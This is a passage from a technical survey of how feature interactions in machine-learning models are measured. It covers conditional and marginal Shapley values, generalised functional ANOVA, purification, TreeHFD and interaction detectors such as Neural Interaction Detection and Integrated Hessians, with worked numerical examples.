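the probability of the label $y$ given the kept features. Every dividend then depends only on the data, so all perfect classifiers have the same conditional interactions, whatever their architecture. To test the corresponding claim for single features, they predicted LSD use from ten other drugs and trained a separate random forest on each of the 1,024 feature subsets. The average gain in accuracy from adding a feature agreed with the conditional Shapley values of one forest trained on all ten. This is good evidence that conditional scores measure what features reveal about the label. It also explains why they are a poor guide to how a particular network computes its answer.

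Marginal replacement performs badly in another of their experiments. They generated data with 20 features that normally agree, and made outliers by flipping the first five. A model detected the outliers perfectly, so a correct explanation should rank those five features highest. Marginal Shapley values failed to do so for a quarter of the outliers at the lowest noise level and for two-thirds at the highest, while conditional values made far fewer errors. Marginal replacement mixes values from different rows, which breaks the agreement among features and creates new outliers. But the task favours conditional replacement, because an outlier here is by definition an input that breaks the usual correlations.

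### Why the axioms do not settle it

Many people justify Shapley values with a theorem that only one way of sharing out $v$ satisfies a short list of reasonable axioms. In *The Many Shapley Values for Model Explanation*, Sundararajan and Najmi (2019) point out that the theorem takes $v$ as given, so conditional, marginal and fixed-baseline replacement each produce their own "unique" Shapley values. One axiom gives zero credit to a feature that adds nothing to $v$. A feature that the network ignores can still change a conditional $v$, so it can receive credit without violating the axiom. In their example, a linear model of diabetes progression ignored seven of its ten features, but conditional Shapley values still gave those seven credit. They prefer a fixed baseline, for which they prove a separate uniqueness result that refers to $f$ itself.

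Chen and colleagues argue that the choice of reference distribution should depend on the purpose of the explanation. A loan applicant wants to know what the bank's model responds to, so the explanation should be true to the model. A biologist looking for genes that affect a drug response cares about the process behind the data, and any one model is only a means of studying it.

They tested the first case with a logistic regression that predicts loan defaults. For each applicant, they ranked the features by Shapley value and set them to their means one at a time. The marginal ranking lowered the predicted log-odds of default much more than the conditional ranking did. This result was nearly guaranteed, because in a linear model the marginal Shapley value of a feature is $\beta_i(x_i - \mu_i)$, its coefficient times its distance from the mean, which is exactly how much the log-odds fall when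 that feature moves to its mean. The test confirms that the marginal score measures the effect of moving a feature to its mean, but it doesn't show that this effect is what applicants should want to know.

The biological experiment used real gene-expression data from leukaemia patients and a simulated drug response, which was the sum of 40 of 1,000 genes plus noise. The model was a Lasso, a linear regression that tends to keep one gene from a correlated group and drop the rest. The conditional ranking recovered more of the 40 genes than the marginal one because it also assigned importance to genes the model had dropped. With an elastic net, which spreads its coefficients over correlated genes, the marginal scores also spread importance across those genes. So the apparent choice between value functions can partly be a choice between models.

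*True to the Model or True to the Data?* nonetheless says that being true to the model is the best choice for most applications. *Epistemic values in feature importance methods* (2021) objects that this preference is a value judgement, and that it makes the model's effect on real populations harder to assess by separating the model from the setting in which people use it.

The field has not since settled on one version. *Computing Conditional Shapley Values Using Tabular Foundation Models* (2026) says the conditional version has become standard, but Gnasso (2026), in *Semiparametric Inference for Conditional Shapley Feature Importance*, notes that recent releases of widely used software default to the marginal version. Gnasso, who works on the conditional version, says that the two estimate different quantities and that neither is always preferable.

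The choice of reference distribution matters more for interactions than for single features, because "these two features interact" sounds like a claim about the function. With conditional replacement, it can instead mean that knowing both features changes the expected output by more or less than the sum of the changes from knowing each feature alone.

The results also depend on which features the analysis includes. Chen and colleagues trained a linear model to predict mortality from age, income, blood pressure and waist circumference. When they added body mass index to the explanation, it received credit even though it was not an input to the model. By the same logic, adding any correlated column to the analysis can add interactions without changing the network.

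### Restricting or weighting the replacements

Taufiq, Blöbaum and Minorics (2023), in *Manifold Restricted Interventional Shapley Values*, try to keep the idea of an intervention while avoiding unrealistic inputs. Their method, ManifoldShap, uses the value function

$$v(S) = \mathbb{E}[f(X) \mid do(X_S = x_S),\ X \in \mathcal{Z}],$$

where $\mathcal{Z}$ is a region around the data. In the simplest case, one draws replacements from the marginal distribution, discards every mixed input that falls outside $\mathcal{Z}$, and averages the outputs for the rest. A classifier trained to recognise realistic inputs can decide which ones to keep. Changing the network outside $\mathcal{Z}$ then has no effect on the scores.

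The restriction brings some of the dependence back, however. Take $f = x_1+x_2$ at $(1,1)$ with a correlation of 0.8, and let $\mathcal{Z}$ contain the inputs whose two features differ by no more than a set amount. The interaction then depends on that amount:

| Largest difference allowed | Share of data inside $\mathcal{Z}$ | Interaction |
|---|---|---|
| no limit | 100% | 0 |
| 2 | 99.8% | −0.57 |
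| 1 | 89% | −1.45 |
| 0.5 | 57% | −1.84 |

With no limit, this is ordinary marginal replacement. As the band narrows, keeping feature 1 at 1 forces the replacements for feature 2 closer to 1, so the main effects again count shared information twice. Even a feature the model doesn't use can get a main effect. For $f = x_1$ and a limit of 1, feature 2 gets 0.72. The broadest band in the table gives a much smaller spurious interaction than the −1.6 from full conditioning, but the size of an interaction now depends on where the analyst draws the edge of the data.

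Yeh, Lee and colleagues (2022), in *Threading the Needle of On and Off-Manifold Value Functions for Shapley Explanations*, weight outputs by how common their inputs are. With a fixed baseline $b$, their value function is

$$v(S) = f(x_S, b_{\bar S})\,p(x_S, b_{\bar S}),$$

where $p$ is the density of the data. They prove that it is the only value function that satisfies a set of axioms covering both the model and the data. One axiom requires robustness: if two models differ greatly only where the density is very low, their value functions must be close.

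Conditional value functions fail this requirement, even though they are generally thought to stay on the data. When the kept values are rare, every input that shares them has low density, so the conditional average depends entirely on outputs in a sparse region. Yeh and colleagues fine-tuned a biased income model to hide its use of sex on unusual inputs, while leaving over 99% of its test predictions unchanged. The measured importance of sex fell by more than half with conditional values computed by sampling, but only slightly with density weighting.

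Taufiq and colleagues object that density weighting explains the product $f \cdot p$ instead of the model $f$. In their example, the features are independent and standard normal, and $f = e^{x_1^2/2}$. Multiplying by the density cancels $x_1$ and leaves a function of $x_2$, so the only feature the model uses gets no credit.

Density weighting can also create interactions. If a network always outputs 1, its weighted value function equals the density. With the same two features and a baseline of $(0,0)$, the density is 0.159 at the baseline, 0.097 with only one feature set to 1, and 0.059 with both set to 1. The mixed difference is about 0.025, although the network's output never changes. Density weighting is therefore unsuitable for deciding whether a network combines its features, even if it is robust.

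### Estimating the conditional distribution

Conditional replacement requires the distribution of the removed features given the kept ones, for every subset of kept features. *shapr* (2025), which describes a software package for this purpose, warns that marginal scores can mislead when features are highly dependent. But a poor estimate of the conditional distribution can mislead just as badly.

The most direct approach is to average the model's outputs over the data rows that exactly match the kept values. Sundararajan and Najmi show how this fails with continuous features. If each of an input's values is unique in the dataset, the only matching row is the input itself, so $v(S) = f(x)$ for every nonempty $S$. Every feature then gets the same Shapley value, regardless of the model.

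Exact matching also creates interactions that are artefacts of the matching rule. Let $D$ be the difference between $f(x)$ and the average output. Every main effect equals $D$, every pair's dividend equals $-D$, every triple's equals $D$, and so on with alternating signs. An input with ten features would have 45 pairwise interactions of identical size. Accepting rows that nearly match avoids this extreme, but the scores depend on how close a match must be. Sundararajan and Najmi tried tolerances of 0.1 and 0.2 standard deviations on their diabetes data and got different scores.

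Another option is to assume a form for the distribution. If the features are jointly normal, the conditional means follow from the covariance matrix, as in the formula $\rho x_1$ above. An error in the assumed correlation then causes an error in the measured interaction. For $x_1+x_2$ at $(1,1)$, assuming a correlation of 0.6 instead of 0.8 changes the measured interaction from −1.6 to −1.2.

Frye and colleagues offer two more flexible methods. One trains a generative model to produce replacement values, but Yeh and colleagues found that its samples are not always consistent with the kept values. The other trains a second network, called a surrogate, to predict $f(x)$ from masked inputs, so that its output estimates $v(S)$ directly. Yeh and colleagues prove that the surrogate with the lowest possible error on the training data reproduces the exact-matching estimate, including its faults.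 Regularisation can prevent this, but a low error is only weak evidence that the surrogate is accurate. Yeh and colleagues altered one surrogate so that the importance of the sex feature fell by more than half, while the validation error changed only from 0.0278 to 0.0277.

Gnasso addresses the uncertainty more formally, with confidence intervals for the conditional importance of single features. The method estimates the dependence between features with a copula, a function that describes how variables depend on one another separately from their individual distributions. If the chosen family of copulas does not include the true one, the resulting bias is at most proportional to the square root of the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of the mismatch. In a simulation with 500 observations and five independent features, the nominal 95% intervals contained the true value 91% to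 96% of the time. Independent features are an easy case for a method meant for dependent ones.

### Conditional interactions in recent work

In *InstaSHAP*, Enouen and Liu (2025) apply conditional value functions directly to interactions. They prove that, when features are correlated, the functions with no conditional interactions form a strictly smaller class than the additive functions. For example, the sum $x_1+x_2$ is additive but falls outside that smaller class.

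They call an interaction synergy if the covariance between its dividend and the model's output over the data is positive, and redundancy if it is negative. They also show that Faith-Shap, which approximates $v$ by a sum of main effects and low-order interactions, cannot distinguish synergy from redundancy.

The labels usefully describe information in the data, but they do not show whether a function is additive. For $x_1+x_2$, where the features are standard normal with correlation $\rho$, the covariance is $-2\rho(1+\rho)$, so the sum counts as redundancy when $\rho$ is positive and as synergy when it is negative. For the product $x_1x_2$, the covariance is $1-3\rho^2$, so a pure interaction counts as redundancy when $|\rho|$ exceeds about 0.58.

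Their real examples have the same ambiguity. In bicycle rental data, the effect of the hour depends on whether it is a working day, which they classify as synergy. An additive model left 17.4% of the variance unexplained, compared with 6.6% for a neural network. In forest cover data, elevation and soil type largely convey the same information, which they classify as redundancy. Yet an additive model reached only 72.4% accuracy, compared with 80.4% for a neural network and 82.2% for a model with low-order interactions. Correlation alone would not produce that gap, because an additive model can fit an additive target however correlated its features are, so some of the features probably also interact in the ordinary sense.

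Enouen and Liu suggest training an additive model as a check on Shapley values. If it matches the original model's accuracy, they consider the single-feature scores generally trustworthy. But by their own theorem, these scores can include an interaction even when an additive model fits perfectly. For $x_1+x_2$ at a correlation of 0.8, the conditional Shapley values split an interaction of −1.6 between the two features.

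*Exactly Computing do-Shapley Values* (Witter, Parafita and colleagues, 2026) uses a causal value function instead, and extends its algorithm to interaction indices. It applies the $do$ operation to the real-world features, so setting one feature can change others that it causes. Janzing and colleagues apply the operation to the numbers entered into a program.

For the sum $x_1+x_2$ with correlated standard normal features, the causal interaction depends on where the correlation comes from. If a hidden common cause produces it, setting one feature does not change the other, and the interaction is zero. If feature 1 causes feature 2, setting feature 1 shifts the expected value of feature 2 by $\rho x_1$, but setting feature 2 does not change feature 1. The interaction is then $-\rho x_1$. At $(1,1)$ with a correlation of 0.8, this is −0.8, half the conditional interaction, which counts the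 shared information in both directions. Both causal structures can produce the same data, so an analyst has to justify the causal graph before interpreting the interaction.

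## Separating interaction from dependence between inputs

When inputs are correlated, conditional replacement gives the additive function $x_1+x_2$ an interaction, because it counts information that the features share. Marginal replacement correctly gives it none, but relies on the network's outputs for inputs that almost never occur. The generalised functional ANOVA is designed to avoid both problems. It weights the network's outputs by how often the inputs occur in the data, and still gives every additive function an interaction of zero.

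### Orthogonality within each set

The decomposition writes a function as a sum with one term for each set of features:

$$f(X) = \sum_{S} f_S(X_S).$$

When features are independent, all these terms are uncorrelated with one another. Dependent features rule this out, since even $x_1$ and $x_2$ are then correlated. Charles Stone in 1994 and Giles Hooker in 2007 therefore used a weaker condition, under which each term must be orthogonal to every function of a smaller subset of its own features:

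$$\mathbb{E}\big[f_S(X_S)\,g(X_T)\big] = 0 \quad \text{for every } T \subsetneq S \text{ and every function } g.$$

Two terms are orthogonal here if their product averages to zero over the data. For a pair, $f_{12}$ must average to zero given any value of $x_1$, and also given any value of $x_2$. Terms whose feature sets are not nested, such as $f_1$ and $f_2$, or $f_{12}$ and $f_3$, can still be correlated. In *Generalized Functional ANOVA*, Ferrere, Bousquet and colleagues (2026) call this hierarchical orthogonality and trace it to Stone's paper. Hooker recast it as an optimisation problem.

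An additive function $c + g_1(x_1) + g_2(x_2)$ can be put in the required form by subtracting the mean of each $g_i$ from it, adding both means to $c$, and setting $f_{12} = 0$. This meets the orthogonality requirements, because the main effects only have to be orthogonal to constants and zero is orthogonal to everything. Under the conditions discussed below, a function has only one such decomposition, so the interaction of an additive function is zero even when the inputs are correlated. For $x_1+x_2$ at $(1,1)$ with a correlation of 0.8, the main effects are both 1 and the interaction is 0, whereas conditional replacement gave main effects of 1.8 and an interaction of −1.6.

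The difference comes from how the main effects are defined. Averaging $f$ over the data with $x_1$ held fixed gives

$$\mathbb{E}[f(X) \mid X_1 = x_1] = f_\emptyset + f_1(x_1) + \mathbb{E}[f_2(X_2) \mid X_1 = x_1].$$

Conditional replacement assigns the last term to feature 1, although the term describes the information feature 1 gives about feature 2's effect. The generalised ANOVA assigns it to feature 2. As a result, $f_1$ and $f_2$ depend on each other and must be solved for together, so the decomposition has no formula as simple as the one for dividends.

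### The product of two correlated features

When two features are correlated, $f_{12}$ is still the pure interaction, which is what remains after subtracting the best additive approximation. König, Günther and von Luxburg (2024) prove this in *Disentangling Interactions and Dependencies in Feature Attribution* and work out an example that contains the product $x_1x_2$.

Let the features be standard normal with correlation $\rho$. Given $x_1$, the product averages to $\rho x_1^2$, and $X_2^2 - 1$ averages to $\rho^2(x_1^2-1)$. Both involve $x_1$ only through its square, which suggests an additive approximation built from squares:

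$$g = \rho + a(x_1^2 + x_2^2 - 2).$$

The remainder $h = x_1x_2 - g$ must average to zero given $x_1$. Its average is

$$\mathbb{E}[h \mid X_1 = x_1] = \big(\rho - a(1+\rho^2)\big)(x_1^2-1),$$

which is zero for every $x_1$ only if $a = \rho/(1+\rho^2)$. By symmetry, the same value works given $x_2$.

The product has variance $1+\rho^2$. Each square has variance 2, and the covariance of the two squares is $2\rho^2$, so the variance of $g$ is $4a^2(1+\rho^2) = 4\rho^2/(1+\rho^2)$. Since $g$ and $h$ are uncorrelated, subtraction gives

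$$\mathrm{Var}(h) = 1+\rho^2 - \frac{4\rho^2}{1+\rho^2} = \frac{(1-\rho^2)^2}{1+\rho^2}.$$

Dividing by the total variance gives the pure interaction's share:

$$\frac{\mathrm{Var}(h)}{\mathrm{Var}(x_1x_2)} = \left(\frac{1-\rho^2}{1+\rho^2}\right)^2.$$

| Correlation | Share of variance | Pure interaction at (2, 2) | Pure interaction at (2, −2) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100% | 4 | −4 |
| 0.5 | 36% | 1.10 | −6.90 |
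| 0.9 | 1.1% | 0.12 | −7.88 |
| 0.99 | 0.01% | 0.01 | −7.99 |

A network that computes this product exactly is therefore pure interaction when the inputs are independent, but about 99% additive when their correlation is 0.9. In the correlated case, a sum of two squared terms, one for each input, reproduces nearly all of the network's output.

At a correlation of 0.99, the product and the average of squares are nearly equal on the data. At $(2,2)$, the pure interaction is 0.01 for the product and 0 for the average of squares, whereas marginal replacement gave 4 and 0. More generally, if two functions of two features have a root-mean-square difference of $d$ on the data, their pure interactions have a root-mean-square difference of at most $d$, because subtracting the best additive approximation never increases this difference.

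This guarantee does not cover unusual inputs. The last column shows that at $(2,-2)$ the pure interaction grows with the correlation until it is almost twice the size of the output. Such inputs practically never occur at a correlation of 0.9, so they barely affect the share of variance, but anyone who measures the interaction at one of them is still relying on the network's extrapolation.

### A third feature that can stand in

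With three or more features, a pair's term can differ from the residual of the best additive model. Suppose the function is again $x_1x_2$, where $x_1$ and $x_2$ are independent and each equally likely to be −1 or 1. A third feature, $x_3$, equals $x_1x_2$ 90% of the time and $-x_1x_2$ otherwise.

The product averages to zero given either $x_1$ or $x_2$, so it already meets Stone and Hooker's condition. The interaction of features 1 and 2 then accounts for 100% of the variance, and feature 3, which the function does not use, accounts for none. But an additive model of all three features can approximate the product with $0.8x_3$, which explains 64% of the variance and leaves 36% unexplained. The 100% figure describes how the function combines its inputs, while the 36% figure is more useful for deciding whether an additive model would predict well enough.

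### Interaction and dependence in predictive power

König and colleagues use pure interactions to study how well features predict a target $Y$. They define the predictive power of a set of features as the variance of $Y$ that the best predictor using only those features can explain:

$$V(S) = \mathrm{Var}\big(\mathbb{E}[Y \mid X_S]\big).$$

Two features together may predict more or less than the sum of what each predicts alone. The gap is $\Psi = V(\{1,2\}) - V(\{1\}) - V(\{2\})$, the mixed difference of $V$. König and colleagues call it the cooperative impact and split it with a method called DIP ("disentangling interactions and dependencies").

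Write the best predictor from both features as $g_1 + g_2 + h$, where $h$ is the pure interaction. Then

$$V(\{1,2\}) = \mathrm{Var}(g_1) + \mathrm{Var}(g_2) + 2\,\mathrm{Cov}(g_1,g_2) + \mathrm{Var}(h),$$

$$V(\{1\}) = \mathrm{Var}(g_1) + \mathrm{Var}\big(\mathbb{E}[g_2 \mid X_1]\big) + 2\,\mathrm{Cov}(g_1,g_2),$$

and $V(\{2\})$ has the same form as $V(\{1\})$. The pure interaction is missing from the second line because it averages to zero given $x_1$. Subtracting gives

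$$\Psi = \mathrm{Var}(h) - \Big[\mathrm{Var}\big(\mathbb{E}[g_1 \mid X_2]\big) + \mathrm{Var}\big(\mathbb{E}[g_2 \mid X_1]\big) + 2\,\mathrm{Cov}(g_1,g_2)\Big].$$

The terms in brackets all come from dependence and vanish when the features are independent. The two variances measure how well each feature predicts the other's main effect. They represent redundancy and always lower $\Psi$. The covariance can have either sign.

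In their main example, $Y = X_1 + X_2 + \sqrt{6}\,X_1X_2$, and the features are standard normal with a covariance of 0.5. The total variance is $2 + 1 + 6 \times 1.25 = 10.5$. Each feature alone explains $1.5^2 + 3 = 5.25$, half of the total, so $\Psi = 0$. The formula for the product gives a pure interaction of $6 \times 0.75^2/1.25 = 2.7$. The dependence part is also 2.7, made up of 0.74 from the two variances and 1.96 from the covariance term.

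Independent features with $Y = X_1 + X_2$ have the same profile, since each feature again explains half of the variance. The fractions of variance explained by each subset are therefore not enough to distinguish a case with neither interaction nor dependence from one with a good deal of both.

The next table adds three of their examples with binary features, each equally likely to be 0 or 1. The last two columns add up to $\Psi$.

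| Target | Features | $V(\{1\})$ | $V(\{2\})$ | $V(\{1,2\})$ | $\Psi$ | Due to interaction | Due to dependence |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| $X_1+X_2+\sqrt{6}X_1X_2$ | normal, covariance 0.5 | 5.25 | 5.25 | 10.5 | 0 | 2.7 | −2.7 |
| $4X_1+4X_2$ | agree 75% of the time | 9 | 9 | 12 | −6 | 0 | −6 |
| $4X_1+2X_2$ | agree 25% of the time | 2.25 | 0 | 3 | 0.75 | 0 | 0.75 |
| $8(X_1 \text{ or } X_2)-1$ | agree 75% of the time | 9 | 9 | 15 | −3 | 3 | −6 |

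The third row shows how an additive target can appear to contain an interaction. The target is a student's exam score, $X_1$ records whether the student did the homework, and $X_2$ records whether the student attended a review session. Attending adds two points, but most students who attend have skipped the homework, which lowers the score by four. These effects cancel on average, so the average score is the same with and without attendance, and attendance helps predict the score only when homework is also known.

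König and colleagues found the same pattern in data on wine quality. Residual sugar predicts little alone but improves predictions a great deal alongside the other features. Sugar makes wine denser, and sugar and density have opposite effects on quality, which largely cancel unless a model includes both. In the California housing data, by contrast, longitude and latitude matter mostly through interactions, because neither identifies a place without the other.

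DIP describes the best predictor of a target, not a particular network. To study a network, one can take $Y$ to be the network's output, and the same algebra splits its variance. The result depends on how well the additive model fits, since any variance it misses counts as interaction. For the product at a correlation of 0.9, an additive model with only linear effects explains none of the variance, so the measured interaction would be 100% instead of 1%.

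### Purification

Lengerich and colleagues compute the decomposition for functions that are constant within boxes, such as sums of decision trees. The joint effect of two features is then a table, with a row for each interval of feature 1 and a column for each interval of feature 2. Their algorithm, which they call purification, moves averages out of this table:

1. Take the mean of each row, weighted by how common each cell is in the data. Subtract it from the row and add it to feature 1's main effect.
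2. Do the same for the columns and feature 2.
3. Repeat both steps, because changing the columns disturbs the row means, until all the means are zero.
4. Move the means of the main effects into the constant.

The procedure starts with the tables for three or more features and moves their means into smaller tables. Each step subtracts an amount from one term and adds it to another, so the predictions never change.

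Take the logical AND of two bits that are each equally likely to be 0 or 1 and that agree 80% of the time. Purification splits it as follows:

| Input | Probability | AND | Additive part | Pure interaction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (0, 0) | 0.4 | 0 | −0.1 | 0.1 |
| (0, 1) | 0.1 | 0 | 0.4 | −0.4 |
| (1, 0) | 0.1 | 0 | 0.4 | −0.4 |
| (1, 1) | 0.4 | 1 | 0.9 | 0.1 |

The pure interaction has a variance of 0.04 out of 0.24, a share of 17%. If the bits were independent, the share would be 33%.

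Dependence also slows the algorithm. The first pass over the rows leaves column means of ±0.16. Removing those leaves row means of ±0.096, and removing those leaves column means of ±0.058. Each pass multiplies the remaining means by 0.6, the correlation between the bits. Lengerich and colleagues state a bound under which the remainder at least halves with every pass, but the remainder in this example eventually exceeds that bound. In their simulations, the first pass moved nearly everything, but they drew the cell weights at random instead of concentrating them along a diagonal.

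Purification can substantially change the effects measured in real models. Lengerich and colleagues trained boosted trees on the California housing data and plotted the joint effect of latitude and longitude. Before purification, the most expensive property appeared to be in the Pacific Ocean. Purification removed this anomaly by moving the influence of Los Angeles and San Francisco into the main effects.

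### TreeHFD

Purification requires cell weights, and the joint distribution is hard to estimate when there are many features. In *Tree Ensemble Explainability through the Hoeffding Functional Decomposition and TreeHFD Algorithm*, Bénard (2025) instead estimates the Hoeffding decomposition directly from a sample of data. Wassily Hoeffding introduced this decomposition for independent variables in 1948.

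TreeHFD decomposes each tree in an ensemble separately, then adds the results to get the decomposition of the ensemble. For each tree, it divides the input space into a grid using all the values at which the tree splits each feature. Every term of the decomposition is constant within each grid cell, so TreeHFD only has to find a finite list of cell values. It does this by least squares, with penalties for failing to reproduce the tree's output and for slices whose mean is not zero. The amount of computation grows linearly with the sample size but exponentially with the depth of the trees, and by default TreeHFD includes no terms with more than two features.

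Bénard proves that TreeHFD assigns no interaction between two features if no individual tree in the ensemble combines them. This is slightly weaker than the guarantee for the exact decomposition. If the interactions in two trees cancel, the ensemble is additive, but TreeHFD may still report some interaction because it uses a different grid for each tree.

To test accuracy, Bénard used six standard normal features, with a correlation of 0.5 between every pair, and the target $\sin(2\pi x_1) + x_1x_2 + x_3x_4$ plus noise. The pure interaction in each product then has a variance of 0.45. For boosted trees trained on 5,000 observations, TreeHFD recovered each interaction with a mean squared error of 0.04, compared with 0.35 and 0.27 for TreeSHAP, a widely used algorithm for computing Shapley values of tree models. TreeSHAP is not designed to compute this decomposition, so its larger errors are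 expected, but they show how far its interactions are from pure ones. With random forests, TreeHFD's errors rose to 0.10 and 0.29, which also include what the forests failed to learn.

On nine real datasets, main effects and pairwise interactions together explained at least 97% of the variance of the boosted trees' output. An interaction should have zero correlation with its own main effects. In the datasets where Bénard reports this correlation, it never exceeded 0.07, whereas for TreeSHAP it reached 0.9.

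TreeHFD can be applied to neural networks only through a substitute tree model. *Hoeffding Concept Bottleneck Models with Applications to Overhead Images* (Bénard, Arfib and colleagues, 2026) uses a vision-language model to score images on concepts such as "beak", trains boosted trees to predict the class from those scores, and decomposes the trees. Any interaction found this way is between concepts in the tree model and need not exist between pixels in the network.

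### Explicit formulas

Recent work replaces these iterative and tree-based methods with formulas that apply to any model. The idea is easiest to see with bits. Ferrere, Bousquet and colleagues (2025), in *Fourier Analysis on the Boolean Hypercube via Hoeffding Functional Decomposition*, build each term from a function that alternates between plus and minus, divided by the probability of the features' values. For two bits, this function is

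$$\psi_{12}(x_1,x_2) = \frac{\pm 1}{4\,p(x_1,x_2)},$$

with a plus sign when the bits agree and a minus sign when they differ. Averaging over $x_2$ for a fixed $x_1$ multiplies each value by its probability, which cancels the denominator and leaves $+1$ and $-1$ to add up to zero. In the AND example, the probabilities are 0.4 and 0.1, which is why the pure interaction is four times as large where the bits differ.

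For two bits, this leads to a formula that separates the function from the data. Let $D$ be the ordinary mixed difference, $f(1,1) - f(1,0) - f(0,1) + f(0,0)$. The additive terms cancel in $D$, so $D$ fixes the size of the pure interaction, whose variance is

$$\mathrm{Var}(f_{12}) = \frac{D^2}{\dfrac{1}{p(0,0)} + \dfrac{1}{p(0,1)} + \dfrac{1}{p(1,0)} + \dfrac{1}{p(1,1)}}.$$

The numerator depends only on the function and the denominator only on the data. For AND, $D = 1$ and the denominator is 25, which gives 0.04 again.

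*Exact Functional ANOVA Decomposition for Categorical Inputs Models* (Ferrere, Bousquet and colleagues, March 2026), from the same group, extends the construction to features with any number of categories. The method again divides by the probability of the values, and finds the coefficients by solving a system of linear equations. When the system includes every combination of categories, the method is practical up to about 10,000 combinations.

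For larger problems they stop early, adding main effects first, then pairs, and so on. Main effects explained only 0.3% of the variance of a transformer that classifies poker hands, as expected, since a hand's value depends on how its cards combine. They also decomposed the probability of a "3" predicted by a small neural network that recognises handwritten digits. Main effects explained 54% of the variance, and 10,000 functions, including interactions between nearby pixels, explained 86%.

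In the May 2026 paper on continuous inputs, Ferrere and colleagues replace the alternating signs with products of Legendre polynomials, a standard family of polynomials that, apart from the constant, average to zero over the interval from −1 to 1. They divide each product by the density of the features it involves and prove that the resulting functions form a Riesz basis. This means that every function with finite variance has exactly one expansion in them, and small changes in the function cause only small changes in the coefficients.

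Ferrere and colleagues' estimator rescales the features to lie between −1 and 1, estimates the densities, and fits the coefficients by least squares. On six datasets, main effects, with pairwise interactions added for three of the datasets, accounted for 88% to 99% of the variance of a neural network's output. The remainder may include higher-order interactions, but it also includes error from the estimated densities and from the limited degree of the polynomials. They call the estimator a proof of concept and leave the study of its statistical accuracy to future work.

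### Nearly deterministic inputs

The theory for continuous inputs assumes that the features fill a box and that their density has an upper limit and a lower limit above zero. Every combination of values in the box must therefore have some chance of occurring. The categorical version works for any distribution, but its decomposition is guaranteed to be unique only if every combination of categories has a positive probability. (Normal features break the continuous rule, since their density falls to zero in the tails. Later work by Chastaing and colleagues and by Il Idrissi and colleagues covers unbounded inputs, and for the product above one can check the orthogonality directly.)

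The formula for two bits shows that the pure interaction shrinks as this condition starts to fail. If the bits disagree with a total probability of $\delta$, the pure interaction in AND has a variance of $\delta(1-\delta)/4$. This is 17% of AND's variance at $\delta = 0.2$, about 1% at 0.01 and 0.1% at 0.001, even though the function stays the same. Estimation also gets harder, because at $\delta = 0.01$ a sample of 1,000 rows contains only about five examples of each kind of disagreement.

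At $\delta = 0$ the decomposition is no longer unique, because the only inputs are $(0,0)$ and $(1,1)$, where AND equals $x_1$, $x_2$ and their average. Main effects become unreliable well before this point. If two features agree 99.9% of the time, a network that returns $x_1$ is almost indistinguishable on the data from one that returns $x_2$, yet the decomposition attributes the whole effect to feature 1 in the first network and to feature 2 in the second.

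A single missing combination of input values can hide an interaction. In the categorical paper, Ferrere and colleagues consider two bits that are never both 1. A constant and two main effects can reproduce any outputs on the three remaining inputs, so every function is additive on this data. One-hot encoding routinely creates this situation, because two columns for the same categorical feature are never both 1.

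Their algorithm handles missing combinations by considering candidate terms from simplest to most complex and keeping only those that earlier terms cannot reproduce. This gives a definite answer, but it depends partly on the order of the terms. For example, if one feature is an exact copy of another, the algorithm attributes the effect to whichever comes first.

The other methods also need a rule for regions with little or no data. TreeHFD gives an empty cell the value of its largest non-empty neighbour. The estimator for continuous inputs divides by a density that may be close to zero, so it replaces any density estimate below a threshold, usually 0.01, with the threshold. Bénard's bound on the remaining overlap between interactions and main effects has the square of the lowest density in its denominator, so it is very loose when some combinations of inputs are rare.

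## Why interaction detectors disagree on the same network

Two interaction detectors can rank the feature pairs in one trained network very differently, even when neither contains a mistake. Some of these disagreements arise because the detectors use different references. Detectors that share a reference can still disagree because they weight the same masked outputs differently, because they divide by different quantities, or because one describes a single input and the other a whole dataset.

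### What each detector computes

Neural Interaction Detection uses only the network's weights. Tsang, Cheng and Liu (2017), in *Detecting Statistical Interactions from Neural Network Weights*, start from the fact that features can interact only if they feed into a common hidden unit. Their score for a pair adds up a contribution from every unit $u$ in the first hidden layer:

$$\omega_{ij} = \sum_u z_u \min\big(|W_{ui}|, |W_{uj}|\big).$$

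Here $W_{ui}$ is the weight from feature $i$ to unit $u$, and $z_u$ is found by multiplying the absolute weights along each path from the unit to the output, then adding the products. If the activation function's slope is at most 1, as a ReLU's is, $z_u$ is an upper limit on how fast the output can change with the unit's value. Tsang and colleagues tried six kinds of average on ten test functions and chose the minimum because it ranked the most true interactions ahead of the first false one. The score is computed without an input, so it doesn't use a reference.

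Integrated Hessians, which Janizek, Sturmfels and Lee (2021) introduced in *Explaining Explanations*, uses second derivatives along the straight line from a baseline $b$ to the input:

$$\Gamma_{ij} = (x_i-b_i)(x_j-b_j)\int_0^1\!\!\int_0^1 \alpha\beta\,\frac{\partial^2 f}{\partial x_i\,\partial x_j}\big(b+\alpha\beta(x-b)\big)\,d\alpha\,d\beta.$$

Integrated Hessians measures interactions by applying Integrated Gradients, a single-feature score, to the Integrated Gradients scores themselves. Expected Hessians, a variant, averages over baselines drawn from the training data. Second derivatives miss the abrupt changes in slope in a ReLU network, so Janizek and colleagues first replace each ReLU with softplus, a smooth approximation, without retraining.

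The other detectors can be written in terms of the value function $v$. Let $\Delta_{ij}(T)$ be the mixed difference of features $i$ and $j$ when the features in $T$ are also present. Archipelago's detector squares it in two contexts, with all the other features present and with none:

$$\tfrac12\left[\left(\frac{\Delta_{ij}(\text{all others})}{h_ih_j}\right)^2+\left(\frac{\Delta_{ij}(\emptyset)}{h_ih_j}\right)^2\right].$$

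The $h$'s are the distances of the two features from their baselines, although Tsang and colleagues set them to 1 for text and images.

The Shapley interaction index averages over every context. With $d$ features,

$$\text{SII}_{ij} = \sum_{T}\frac{|T|!\,(d-|T|-2)!}{(d-1)!}\,\Delta_{ij}(T),$$

so each context size receives the same total weight. The Shapley–Taylor index also requires an order, the size of the largest set it reports. At order 2, a pair's value is

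$$\text{ST}_{ij} = \frac{2}{d}\sum_T \binom{d-1}{|T|}^{-1}\Delta_{ij}(T),$$

which gives more weight to small contexts. At order 3 or above, a pair's value is simply its dividend.

Faith-Shap also requires an order. At order 2, it approximates $v(S)$ by a constant plus a number for each feature and each pair of features in $S$. It fits these numbers by weighted least squares over all subsets, with the most weight on subsets that keep very few or almost all features. The approximation matches $v$ exactly when every feature is present and when none is. Faith-Shap and the two Shapley indices accept any value function, so the user can choose any reference.

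Friedman's $H^2$ is the version of Friedman and Popescu's measure that divides by the variance of the pair's joint effect:

$$H^2_{ij} = \frac{\sum_r\big[F_{ij}(x_{ri},x_{rj})-F_i(x_{ri})-F_j(x_{rj})\big]^2}{\sum_r F_{ij}(x_{ri},x_{rj})^2}.$$

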